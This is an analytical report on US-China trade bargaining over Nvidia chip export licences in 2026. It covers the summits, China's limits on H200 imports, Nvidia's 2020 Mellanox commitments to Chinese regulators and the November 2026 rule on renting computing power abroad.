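The timing of the approvals and Jensen Huang's late addition to Trump's delegation, which he joined in Alaska on the way to China, make a trade look plausible. But the US could have approved these buyers in May without a summit. The January rule had invited applications, Nvidia had received a first small licence in February, and its lawyer had passed draft conditions between US officials and several large Chinese companies, including three of those on the list. Officials may well have timed the approvals to coincide with the summit.

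Approving the buyers before the leaders met would also have been an odd way to bargain, because a negotiator would normally withhold the licences until the other side had promised something in return. The trade teams could have agreed on an exchange beforehand, or the US could have planned to revoke the licences if China didn't make the concessions it wanted, but neither government has described anything like that.

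### Whether Trump and Xi discussed chips

On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed Nvidia's H200 and "guardrails" for AI, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. CSIS reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said there had been no discussion of chip export controls. According to CSIS, Trump's remarks suggested that the leaders said very little about technology beyond working together on AI safety.

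Both statements can be true, because Trump was talking about a chip and Greer about the American rules on selling it. The US had already changed those rules for the H200 and approved the buyers, but it was still unclear whether China would let its companies accept the chips. Trump could have asked Xi about that without offering to change any American control. If he did, he was trying to get China to accept the chips, which is nearly the opposite of demanding a concession for them. Their remarks after Busan had differed in much the same way, with Greer ruling out only Blackwell while Trump had spoken of chips in general.

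Greer's denial is not conclusive. Bessent had reversed a similar denial about the H20 within five weeks. Greer also had a political reason to keep the subjects separate, because members of both parties objected to bargaining with security controls. But he took part in the talks, and the published results are consistent with his denial. CSIS notes that neither government's account of the Beijing meeting explicitly mentioned the competition over technology.

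The US government's account of the Beijing summit discusses rare earths at some length but does not mention chips. The Next Web is therefore wrong to claim that the two issues "sit in the same negotiating folder" in both governments' accounts, though it is right that they did not advance together in Beijing.

The US and China made very little progress on AI safety at this stage. China announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI but gave no date, and the US had made no matching announcement when CSIS published its analysis.

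### The truce extension and the Washington summit

American and Chinese trade officials finished a round of talks in New York before Xi arrived in Washington, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Bessent then met Vice-Premier He Lifeng on 23 September and announced that the two sides would extend the trade truce by two months, moving its expiry from 10 November to 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed the new date on 28 September.

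The extension keeps both the US Affiliates Rule and China's wider rare earth controls suspended. It is a case of issue linkage between states that involves American security controls, but not the limits on Nvidia's chips.

Bessent told Fox News that the negotiators had met to see whether they could do "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He did not commit to finishing one by January. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) describes the truce extension as pushing tariffs, Chinese purchases, rare earths and technology restrictions into the next round of talks.

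China had only partly kept its earlier promises. Bessent said it was on course to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but was behind on the $17 billion of other farm goods promised in Beijing. US officials also said that rare earth deliveries were falling short. The White House said in a statement after the summit that the two sides were still working on the problem, with the aim of "ensuring shipment levels return to appropriate levels" (quoted in Associated Press, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Four months after China agreed to address American concerns about rare earths, neither government had published a figure for that level or a date for reaching it.

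None of the eight points in the official Chinese list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), mentions chips or export licences. The only point about trade covers the Board of Trade, an arrangement to cut tariffs and the extension of the truce. Another point sets up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents.

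The White House announced a few more specific commitments. China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, which The Straits Times puts at roughly 2% of China's annual coal imports. The commitments did not include oil or liquefied natural gas. China also added export controls on two more chemicals used to make fentanyl. *Trump and Xi conclude Washington visit that was short on substance* (Rao, 2026) reports that China promised more student visas as well.

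In *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives*, Holland and Brunnstrom (2026) reported no large public breakthroughs and said major differences over trade, AI, Taiwan and Iran remained unresolved. Trump said "our farmers are going to be happy" but gave reporters no details. A panel introduction in ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) similarly lists technology competition among the questions the summit left open.

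### Chips around the Washington summit

In early September, before Xi's visit, Pao (2026) wrote in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* that a report about the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker had made the planned AI talks less certain. Huang was among the expected guests at the state dinner, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Tim Cook of Apple.

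*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) said on 19 September that Chinese customs was still blocking the H200s the US had licensed. Yet Nvidia made its $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the three months to 25 October, which included the Washington summit.

The sales figure covers a whole quarter, so it does not show whether shipments increased before or after the summit. The sales could reflect a bargain in which China agreed at the summit to admit the chips. Even if China did relax its limits there, the benefit would have gone to Nvidia, to the US Treasury through the 25% tariff, and to Chinese companies that already wanted the chips. China would have been accepting an existing American offer, and the US would have made no new concession on chips in return.

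### Why some figures for the tariff cuts are twice as large

According to CNA's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts on $30 billion* (2026), the US would cut tariffs on $30 billion of Chinese goods, and China would do the same for $30 billion of American goods. A figure of $60 billion for this arrangement combines both sides.

Both numbers measure the value of the goods covered, which is much larger than the tariffs importers would save. For example, if each government cut its tariff on these goods by 10 percentage points, importers in each country would save $3 billion a year.

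Reports differ on how firm the arrangement is. Xinhua lists it as an arrangement the two sides had reached, while The Straits Times describes it as a subject for the new trade council to discuss. Associated Press calls it a pledge that the governments would continue to work on. The White House had published lists of products, so the plan was fairly advanced, but the cuts were still to come.

Most of the goods are uncontroversial. China's list is mainly agricultural, with corn, wheat, dairy products and meat but no soybeans, and it also includes medical equipment and raw materials. The tariff cuts also cover other products, including holiday decorations. The Straits Times points out that China's list seems designed to help it meet the $17 billion farm commitment Trump won in May. Lower tariffs would make American food cheaper for Chinese importers, so the concession he won in September would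 partly help China meet that commitment.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, the US had tightened its rules on advanced AI chips, and China's commerce ministry had expressed "strong dissatisfaction". The leaders were still friendly. Trump told Xi that "we are never going to have a problem" while they were both in charge (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

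Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports one new agreement, to draw up an action plan for what the two sides call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase they had used since the Beijing summit. It mentions no agreement on chips, tariffs or rare earths.

Trump praised the Board of Trade for bringing "greater balance to a very lopsided relationship", though China's commerce ministry said the board had first met, by video, only six days earlier. The White House had announced in September that the board was already operating, but it evidently did not meet until almost six months after the leaders had set it up. A working group on farm trade was due to meet soon afterwards.

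Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely on AI to guard against security risks and keep the technology under human control. This repeated the aim of the dialogue agreed in September. The Chinese account does not report that the exchange planned for November had taken place, or that the channel for AI incidents was working.

Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. The White House said in September that the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua still reported Xi as saying "artificial intelligence" in Shenzhen. The leaders had also differed on substance at the Washington summit, where Trump opposed any new guardrails for AI and said China agreed with him, while Xi said the two countries had a responsibility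 to manage its development.

George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm goods kept coming up because they are easier to agree on than AI or chip controls, and both governments wanted results to show. Trump had a further reason to want results after his party's midterm losses, particularly in farming states.

The main unresolved issue is the truce. Scott Kennedy of CSIS said the most important question before the meeting was what conditions the two sides would need to meet to extend it beyond January. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that he thought the talks might continue up to the deadline, and that the dispute had shifted from tariffs to export controls, with American limits on semiconductors and Chinese limits on rare earths. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit, which Trump is hosting at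 his golf club near Miami.

### What each side gave

The table leaves out statements about Iran, North Korea and other matters unrelated to trade or technology.

| Summit | China | United States | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Approval to buy 200 Boeing aircraft; at least $17 billion of farm goods a year; access for beef and poultry; a promise to address rare earth shortages | Nothing in the White House's list; separately, approval for about ten H200 buyers just before the talks | Boards of Trade and Investment |
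| Washington, September | Tariff cuts on $30 billion of American goods, still to come; at least 10 million tonnes of coal; controls on two more fentanyl chemicals; more student visas | Tariff cuts on $30 billion of Chinese goods, still to come | Two more months of the truce; an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | No new trade concession reported | No new trade concession reported | A plan to write an action plan |

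The record does not support the claim that the US traded chip sales for Chinese concessions in 2026. The May approvals are the only plausible case, because they were a specific and valuable offer and China made its largest purchase commitments the same week. That timing is the only evidence of a trade. Bessent and Howard Lutnick had openly claimed a bargain over the H20, whereas Greer denied that chip controls had even come up in Beijing.

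A trade is also unlikely because China afterwards stopped its companies from taking delivery of the H200. It would have had little reason to do so if it had agreed to buy 200 aircraft and several years of farm goods in exchange for access to the chip. It might have wanted the licences as a concession of principle, or as a step towards Blackwell, but those purchases would have been a lot to give for chips it was keeping out.

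The more convincing exchange involves tariffs and the truce. China buys American goods and allows some rare earth exports, and in return the US keeps its tariffs lower and its Affiliates Rule suspended. Each government can see what it receives, and both have published the terms.

Chip approvals may still have helped to keep this arrangement going. According to CSIS, in December 2025, the month Trump announced the H200 decision, the administration paused plans to punish China for the Salt Typhoon hacks of American phone networks because officials worried that sanctions would damage the trade agreement. If they put off a response to spying to protect the truce, they could also have seen the H200 licences as a way to keep relations calm. The licences would then have been a goodwill gesture that required nothing specific from China in return.

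Even that interpretation fits May much better than November, when the US tightened its chip rules three days before Trump met Xi. An administration that was mainly using chip controls to please China could easily have waited until after the meeting. The tighter rules could instead have been a way to gain leverage before the January deadline, as the May 2025 restrictions were before the London talks. This explanation would be more likely if US officials offered to relax the rules in return for rare earths, in Miami or in the weeks that follow.

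## China's limits on importing the approved chips

A Chinese company that wanted an Nvidia chip in 2025 or 2026 needed a US licence for the sale and Chinese permission to bring the chip into mainland China. Chinese officials let in far fewer chips than the US approved. This weakened the licences as a bargaining tool, because the Chinese government had little reason to make concessions for chips it was keeping out.

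### The H20 inquiry

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over possible national security risks in its H20 chip, according to Caixin Global (2025). The US government had promised licences for the chip 17 days earlier. By August Chinese officials were urging companies not to buy it.

China's guidance was not a formal ban, but it seems to have worked, since Nvidia shipped only a small number of H20s. The US demand for 15% of the revenue was also unresolved at the time, so the guidance may not have been the only obstacle.

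### Deliveries of the H200

Some White House officials had hoped that China would accept a stronger chip than the H20. China did accept the H200, but slowly and in small numbers. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, has to approve each H200 purchase individually, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which draws on a Financial Times report. The US also reviews H200 applications case by case, so each sale needs approval from both governments.

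Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by February 2026. It had halted production for Chinese customers, then restarted it in March. The US cleared about ten Chinese buyers in May, but none of them had received any chips by then.

Some of the early delay may have come from US licence conditions. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House members that detailed checks on smaller users could lead Chinese cloud companies to reject the terms (Evans, 2026, *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*). But several large companies had US approval by May and still received no chips for weeks, which suggests that the Chinese side was holding up deliveries.

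In early July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that each company had to say how many chips it wanted and why, and that the total might be below 200,000. That total was less than half of what the companies had requested, according to Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026).

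On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). He called the quantity exported to mainland China and Hong Kong "trivial". These were the first deliveries since the US had approved the sales (Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026)). Reuters reported the same day that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms had also received US approval to buy advanced Nvidia and AMD chips.

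The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Lenovo and other Nvidia partners told Chinese customers that they could resume ordering, subject to the planning agency's approval. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter to 25 October and stopped shipping in November.

By early November, several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to a Reuters source quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent had received the same number in August, so Chinese officials may have been giving each large company a similar first allotment. The officials had still not approved large-volume imports.

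### Why most of the chips had to stay in Hong Kong

The Chinese government wanted companies to keep most of their US-licensed H200s outside the mainland, to support mainland chipmakers. Regulators told buyers they could send the chips to Hong Kong and use them there, according to now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, another summary of the Financial Times report.

Hong Kong suits this purpose because it is part of China but has its own customs system. A company could train a model there and operate the chips remotely from Beijing or Shenzhen, while its data centres on the mainland still needed processors from Huawei or another domestic supplier. Chinese companies also had few alternatives abroad. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the January policy covers chips sent there, but not those sent to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries.

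Hong Kong has too few data centres, so a company can have permission from both governments to use a chip there but have nowhere to run it. Companies also worried about the city's power supply. Hong Kong reportedly had a stock of about 600,000 H200s in November. Each can draw up to 700 watts, so running them all would take about 420 megawatts before cooling, 28 times the power of the hall that Firebird opened in Armenia. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that they hoped the central government would gradually relax the rule.

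### How the figures fit together

The published totals range from about 10,000 to two million because they describe different stages between an order and a delivery.

| What the figure measures | H200s | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies' reported orders around the start of 2026 | About 2 million | CNAS |
| Most that the January rule would let Nvidia sell to China | 850,000 | CNAS estimate |
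| US approvals in May, at 75,000 for each of ten buyers | Up to 750,000 | CNBC |
| The same approvals, at 100,000 for each buyer | Up to 1 million | Tom's Hardware |
| Purchases the Chinese government was considering in July | Possibly under 200,000 | The Straits Times |
| Chips stored in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 | AsiaOne |
| Chips obtained by each of several large companies | About 10,000 | AsiaOne |

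If the higher figure for US approvals is right, the ten buyers could not all have used their full allowances without exceeding CNAS's estimate of the cap. The lower figure is within that estimate. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong and the tens of thousands delivered to companies total less than 750,000, so the US licences could have covered all of them.

Most of the Hong Kong chips were probably still unsold. Selling 600,000 H200s at an assumed $25,000 each would have brought in $15 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion. The Financial Times had reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, mostly for Chinese customers.

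The $2.4 billion is easier to match with the deliveries. At $25,000 to $35,000 a chip, it would pay for roughly 70,000 to 100,000 H200s, or seven to ten allotments of 10,000. The upper price comes from the unofficial market, where an eight-chip server cost around 2 million yuan in late 2025, or about $35,000 a chip including the rest of the machine. The estimate is rough because Nvidia's figure may include other Hopper products and some of the chips could have stayed in Hong Kong.

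The accounts of what Nvidia shipped are harder to reconcile. Kessler said in July that very few H200s had reached the mainland or Hong Kong. If he and Reuters' sources are both right, nearly all of the 600,000 must have arrived in less than four months. Yet Teter testified in December that Nvidia had shipped a relatively small number to China before it stopped. He may have been counting only the mainland, or only chips that customers had bought. If the stock travelled through the United States, as the licensing policy requires, the US government has already charged its 25% tariff on chips that China has not let in.

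### Why the Chinese government limited purchases

The desire to protect domestic chipmakers best explains the pattern of these limits. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials wanted companies to use H200s for training and to prefer Chinese processors for inference. Domestic chips are weakest at training. Inference gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a large market in which to earn money and improve their products, and H200s used for inference would take orders away from them.

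Analysts interviewed in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) also thought the government made the July decision to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" but was still aiming for self-sufficiency. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that by August domestic chips were taking over the market and Jensen Huang had told investors that Nvidia's share had fallen from 95% to zero.

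Chinese officials were also reluctant to depend more on American technology, and recent events gave them reason to be. The US had blocked the H20 and then released it about three months later, and it could withdraw an H200 licence just as suddenly. A company that builds its data centres around Nvidia's chips and software could lose its supply while expanding. Shipments did stop in November 2026, although Nvidia did not explain why.

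Security risks in the chips are less convincing as the main reason for the limits. Chinese officials do have reason to worry about American proposals to make chips report their location, since this could reveal to a foreign company where China's computing power is. But the government then let its most important technology companies train models on H200s, which it would hardly have done if it thought the chips were seriously compromised. A security inquiry also let officials discourage purchases without admitting that they were protecting Huawei.

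The companies wanted far more chips than they received. An eight-chip H200 server sold for more than 6 million yuan in mainland China at the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. Some buyers used intermediaries and indirect routes. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with US export limits. At list price, the orders were worth over $35 billion, nearly 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the October quarter.

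### What a licence was worth in a negotiation

In negotiations, the US can get no more for the H200 than China would give up to have it. The American debate over the chip was mostly about what it could do and how much selling it would harm US security. Those questions matter for deciding whether to sell, but they do not show what China would offer in return.

Chinese companies wanted H200s, but the Chinese government was rationing them. If the government wanted only 200,000, a licence for 750,000 was worth little more to it than a licence for 200,000, and US negotiators could not trade the other 550,000 for concessions on soybeans or rare earths. ByteDance and Alibaba might have valued the extra chips highly, but they do not set China's tariffs or issue its rare earth licences.

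The licences still gave China some insurance against a shortfall in domestic production. Its leaders could decide to admit more chips, and the stock in Hong Kong would let them do so within days. This makes the offer riskier for the US than it appears from the delivery figures. BIS can stop future shipments by revoking a licence, but would find it much harder to recover chips already in Hong Kong. The US could therefore gain little from the approval at first and still face the full harm to its security later.

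China's import limits also gave its government something to offer. If Nvidia and the White House wanted the chips to enter China, Chinese officials could present their approval as a favour, even though the US had made the original concession.

### Whether China was holding out for Blackwell

The Chinese government may have wanted more H200s than it admitted. It had reason to look uninterested if it expected a better offer, and refusing the H20 had already brought one, as Michael Horowitz had warned. Chinese companies would certainly have liked the newer Blackwell chips. In October 2026, unofficial sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server, over three times the price of an H200 server.

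But this reading relies on the H20 precedent, not on any known Chinese demand. It also fits the government's behaviour poorly. Officials holding out for Blackwell would have had good reason to keep refusing the H200 until Washington offered the better chip. Instead, China started to admit the H200 in July 2026, without a public American offer of anything better, and reserved it for the work that Chinese chips did worst. The order to keep most H200s in Hong Kong makes sense as protection for mainland suppliers but would put little pressure on Washington.

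Easier licence conditions or looser controls on chipmaking machines are a more plausible aim for China than access to Blackwell chips. The import limits served both to help Huawei and to hold out for a better American offer. But industrial policy is enough to explain the limits, and a better offer would have been an added benefit.

### Nvidia's 2020 agreement with Chinese regulators

In 2020 the Chinese government wanted a guaranteed supply of Nvidia's products. Nvidia was buying Mellanox, an Israeli maker of high-speed equipment for linking servers, for $6.9 billion. The deal needed approval from China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), because Mellanox had earned $372 million of its $1.3 billion revenue in China the year before. SAMR found that Nvidia had at least 95% of the Chinese market for processors used in AI, and that Mellanox had 80–85%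 of the market for one important kind of networking equipment.

SAMR approved the purchase that April on seven conditions, two of them confidential. *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020), an analysis by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the published ones. Nvidia had to keep supplying its processors and Mellanox's equipment to China on fair terms, without forcing customers to buy them together. It also had to let customers stockpile up to a year's supply, a condition SAMR had never imposed before. The lawyers thought this condition was partly a precaution against tighter US export controls. Nvidia had to wait six years before asking SAMR to lift any of the conditions.

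One of the confidential conditions became public on 2 December 2026. Teter testified that Nvidia had promised not to move key Mellanox technology from Israel to the United States. He said Chinese regulators had not wanted it to become "U.S. technology" that Chinese customers could no longer buy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia Agreed to 'Non Public' Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026). Trade experts took this to mean production would stay in Israel, where the US government had less control over what reached China.

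John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, called the agreement a "secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Its terms were secret, but Caixin Global (2020) reported at the time that there were confidential conditions. Nvidia took more than three years to tell investors about the agreement and has still not disclosed all its terms.

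CBS News (2026) went further and reported that the agreement had helped state-controlled Chinese companies get around US export controls. Its evidence, summarised in China Money Network's *Nvidia's China Deal Kept From U.S. Investors Raises National Security Questions* (2026), includes a state-owned company's disclosure in May 2024 of a cluster of about 1,000 H800 chips connected with Mellanox equipment. The US had already banned the sale of H800s to China, but the filings do not show whether the company acquired the chips before or after the ban. Nvidia says it has always complied with the rules. The documents support the narrower point that fast networking let Chinese companies get more out of weaker chips, as DeepSeek has described doing.

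The agreement gave the Chinese government legal leverage over Nvidia. In December 2024, the same month the US restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, SAMR began investigating whether Nvidia had broken the agreement's conditions. On 15 September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had. American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks that week (Chan, 2025, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*), and Fortune (2025) reported that observers largely saw the finding as a signal to Washington. Chinese law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's revenue in the previous year.

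Nvidia had promised China a continuing supply of processors that the US then restricted. It said in its filings that it had to honour the commitment and also follow "applicable U.S. export controls". If SAMR's complaint was about chips the US had banned, Nvidia could have satisfied the regulator only by breaking American law.

The investigation then became part of the bargaining between the two governments. About six weeks after the finding, the White House published a list of terms from the Busan summit that included a Chinese promise to end investigations of American chip companies, presumably including this one. China had turned a company's promise in a merger case into something it could offer the US government. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that any deal giving China leverage over Nvidia "is a national security problem for the United States". David Feith, a former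 National Security Council official, said it was "perverse" for American companies to accept Chinese demands quietly while attacking US security rules in public.

There is no evidence that the agreement influenced the US decision to allow H200 sales. Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to lobby for the sales. The 2020 conditions did not let it ship anything without an American licence, and they did not stop China from rejecting the chips. By November 2026, the unsold stock in Hong Kong probably gave Chinese officials more immediate leverage over Nvidia than the conditions did, because they could decide how much of that stock it sold on the mainland.

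## The tightening of controls in November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule that limits how much advanced American computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. The next day Nvidia said it was no longer shipping its licensed chips to China. The rule did not change the January policy on H200 sales, and Nvidia did not say the government had told it to stop. Together, the two steps are the best test so far of whether the US can take back chip access it has allowed, and of how China responds when it does.

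### How Chinese companies used chips they could not buy

A company can train a model on chips in someone else's data centre by renting time on them over the internet. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power this way, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent Blackwell chips to a Chinese company that Nvidia could not sell them to.

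This worked only if someone else owned the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters in guidance that they already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to another country.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted chip supplies to many of these data centres, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 and took 18 months to replace it. In that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes rented capacity as a large source of Chinese computing power and cites an IFP forecast that puts rented capacity at nearly a third of the country's advanced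 computing power.

### What the rule covers

The rule took effect on 19 November as an "interim final rule", meaning that BIS put it into force before taking public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule's two main parts.

The first part applies worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips, or servers containing them, will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are in China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore also counts.

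"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this for each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. Roughly 760 H200s, or 200 of the faster B300s, would reach the threshold. The hall that Firebird opened in Armenia holds more than 6,000 processors, so the threshold is low by the standards of a modern AI data centre.

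Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster between buildings, because the rule adds together data centres that are networked to share work. The rule also covers operators that buy chips for other customers and later rent them to Chinese ones. A Chinese company might still be able to rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators.

The second part of the rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule will probably shift business from local cloud companies to American ones.

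The table shows how a Chinese company's options changed that month.

| Way of getting access | Before November 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Buy H200s for use in mainland China or Hong Kong | US licence, case by case, and Chinese permission | Same rules, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Buy advanced chips for its own data centre elsewhere | US licence, with a presumption of denial | No change |
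| Rent from another company's data centre outside China | No US licence needed for the rental | The data centre's chips need a licence above the threshold |
| Rent from a data centre in the United States | Allowed | Still allowed |

The rule also exempts computing for systems that recommend content or products. The Commerce Department said these systems did not pose the same threat to national security. Online retailers and social media companies use them heavily, so the exemption spares an important part of the business of companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, though the rule still limits their ability to train advanced models.

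Data centres already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". The deadline is 17 February 2027, about five weeks after the trade truce is due to expire. US officials will therefore decide on these licences while negotiating with China over the truce, and could approve or refuse them with those talks in mind. Wang (2026) reports in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that the rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.

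Rented access is much easier to withdraw than a sold chip. An H200 in Shenzhen will keep working after BIS revokes its export licence, but an operator in Malaysia can close a Chinese customer's account in minutes. The operator has a strong reason to comply with a US request to do so, since it needs American permission for its next shipment of chips.

### Bessent against Lutnick

The dispute inside the administration was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. US officials were investigating whether it had illegally diverted chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls.

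Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Megaspeed on the BIS blacklist. He told CNBC on 13 November that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had favoured this for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). When asked to explain the delay, he referred the interviewer to the Commerce Department.

Bessent had reportedly already confronted Lutnick in private. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) cites sources who said that Bessent asked Lutnick at a White House meeting on 5 November why Megaspeed was not on the list, and that Lutnick said he would look into it. The Commerce Department said no such conversation took place.

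According to the same sources, Lutnick had spent a year undoing other officials' efforts to act against Megaspeed because he worried this would escalate the trade war with China. Commerce had not added any company to the blacklist for more than a year. If the sources are right, the US was holding back its export controls to protect the truce, which is a concession even though it issued no licence.

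Lobbying could also explain the delay. The New York Times reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, abruptly stopped an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. That would explain leniency towards one important Nvidia customer, but not a whole year without additions to the blacklist, which concern about the truce explains better.

The new rule was a defeat for Lutnick's Commerce Department. In an unusual disclosure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Free Press Journal's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* cites CNN's sources, who said Commerce had resisted the restrictions for some time while Bessent, Marco Rubio and Jamieson Greer pushed for them.

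President Trump did not take sides. On 16 November, before leaving for Asia, he said that one view "wants to be friendly with China" and the other "wants to have a blowup", and that both were acceptable. He also said he had no plans to replace Lutnick, although Reuters had reported that senior White House officials were discussing it.

Trump's description doesn't fit either man very well. Bessent had negotiated the truce with China and extended it in September, and in 2025 he had said the H20 raised no national security concerns. Lutnick was among the advisers who reportedly talked Trump out of offering Blackwell chips to Xi. Bessent and Greer, who negotiate with China, also had a practical reason to want new restrictions, because China was delivering rare earths more slowly than they wanted and the truce was soon due for renewal.

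Those negotiations may have influenced the timing, as may the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, four days before the announcement. He resigned after reports that he had had an affair with a Megaspeed employee. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, according to Axios. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that Huang had been a main source of the argument for selling chips to China, and that the reports had "put that argument into question".

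Huang had won the H20 and H200 decisions partly through his personal access to Trump, so his loss of standing weakened the officials who agreed with him, even though his private life has no bearing on whether chip sales slow Huawei down. Officials had probably prepared most of the 132-page rule beforehand, since they can hardly have written it in four days. The scandal then made it harder for Commerce to keep blocking the rule.

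### China's response

The Chinese foreign ministry responded on 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, promised "necessary measures" and said the rule "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides", Stan reported. Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) quotes the ministry as calling the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

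The published terms of the truce do not forbid a rule of this kind. The US had promised to suspend the Affiliates Rule, and that suspension still stands. Stan, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which the US holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting critical minerals. Guo's complaint about a "consensus" suggests China understood the truce this way.

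No American official has confirmed such a bargain on the record, but several of the administration's decisions are consistent with it. Commerce stopped adding companies to its blacklist, and the administration had put off sanctions over the Salt Typhoon hacks. If the bargain exists, it is a more convincing example of issue linkage between the two governments than the H200 approvals. The US would be offering restraint in its export controls rather than the chips themselves.

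Such an understanding is easy to reach because neither government has to defend it publicly, but it is fragile because the two sides can disagree about what it covers. US officials could say that the new rule only closed a gap in existing controls, and that China had broken the understanding first by sending magnets too slowly. Chinese officials could say the rule was the kind of new restriction the US had agreed to avoid.

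China could retaliate by letting a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States resume. Manufacturers use these materials in products including semiconductors and ammunition. China had suspended the ban after the Busan summit, and it would resume after 27 November unless China extended the suspension.

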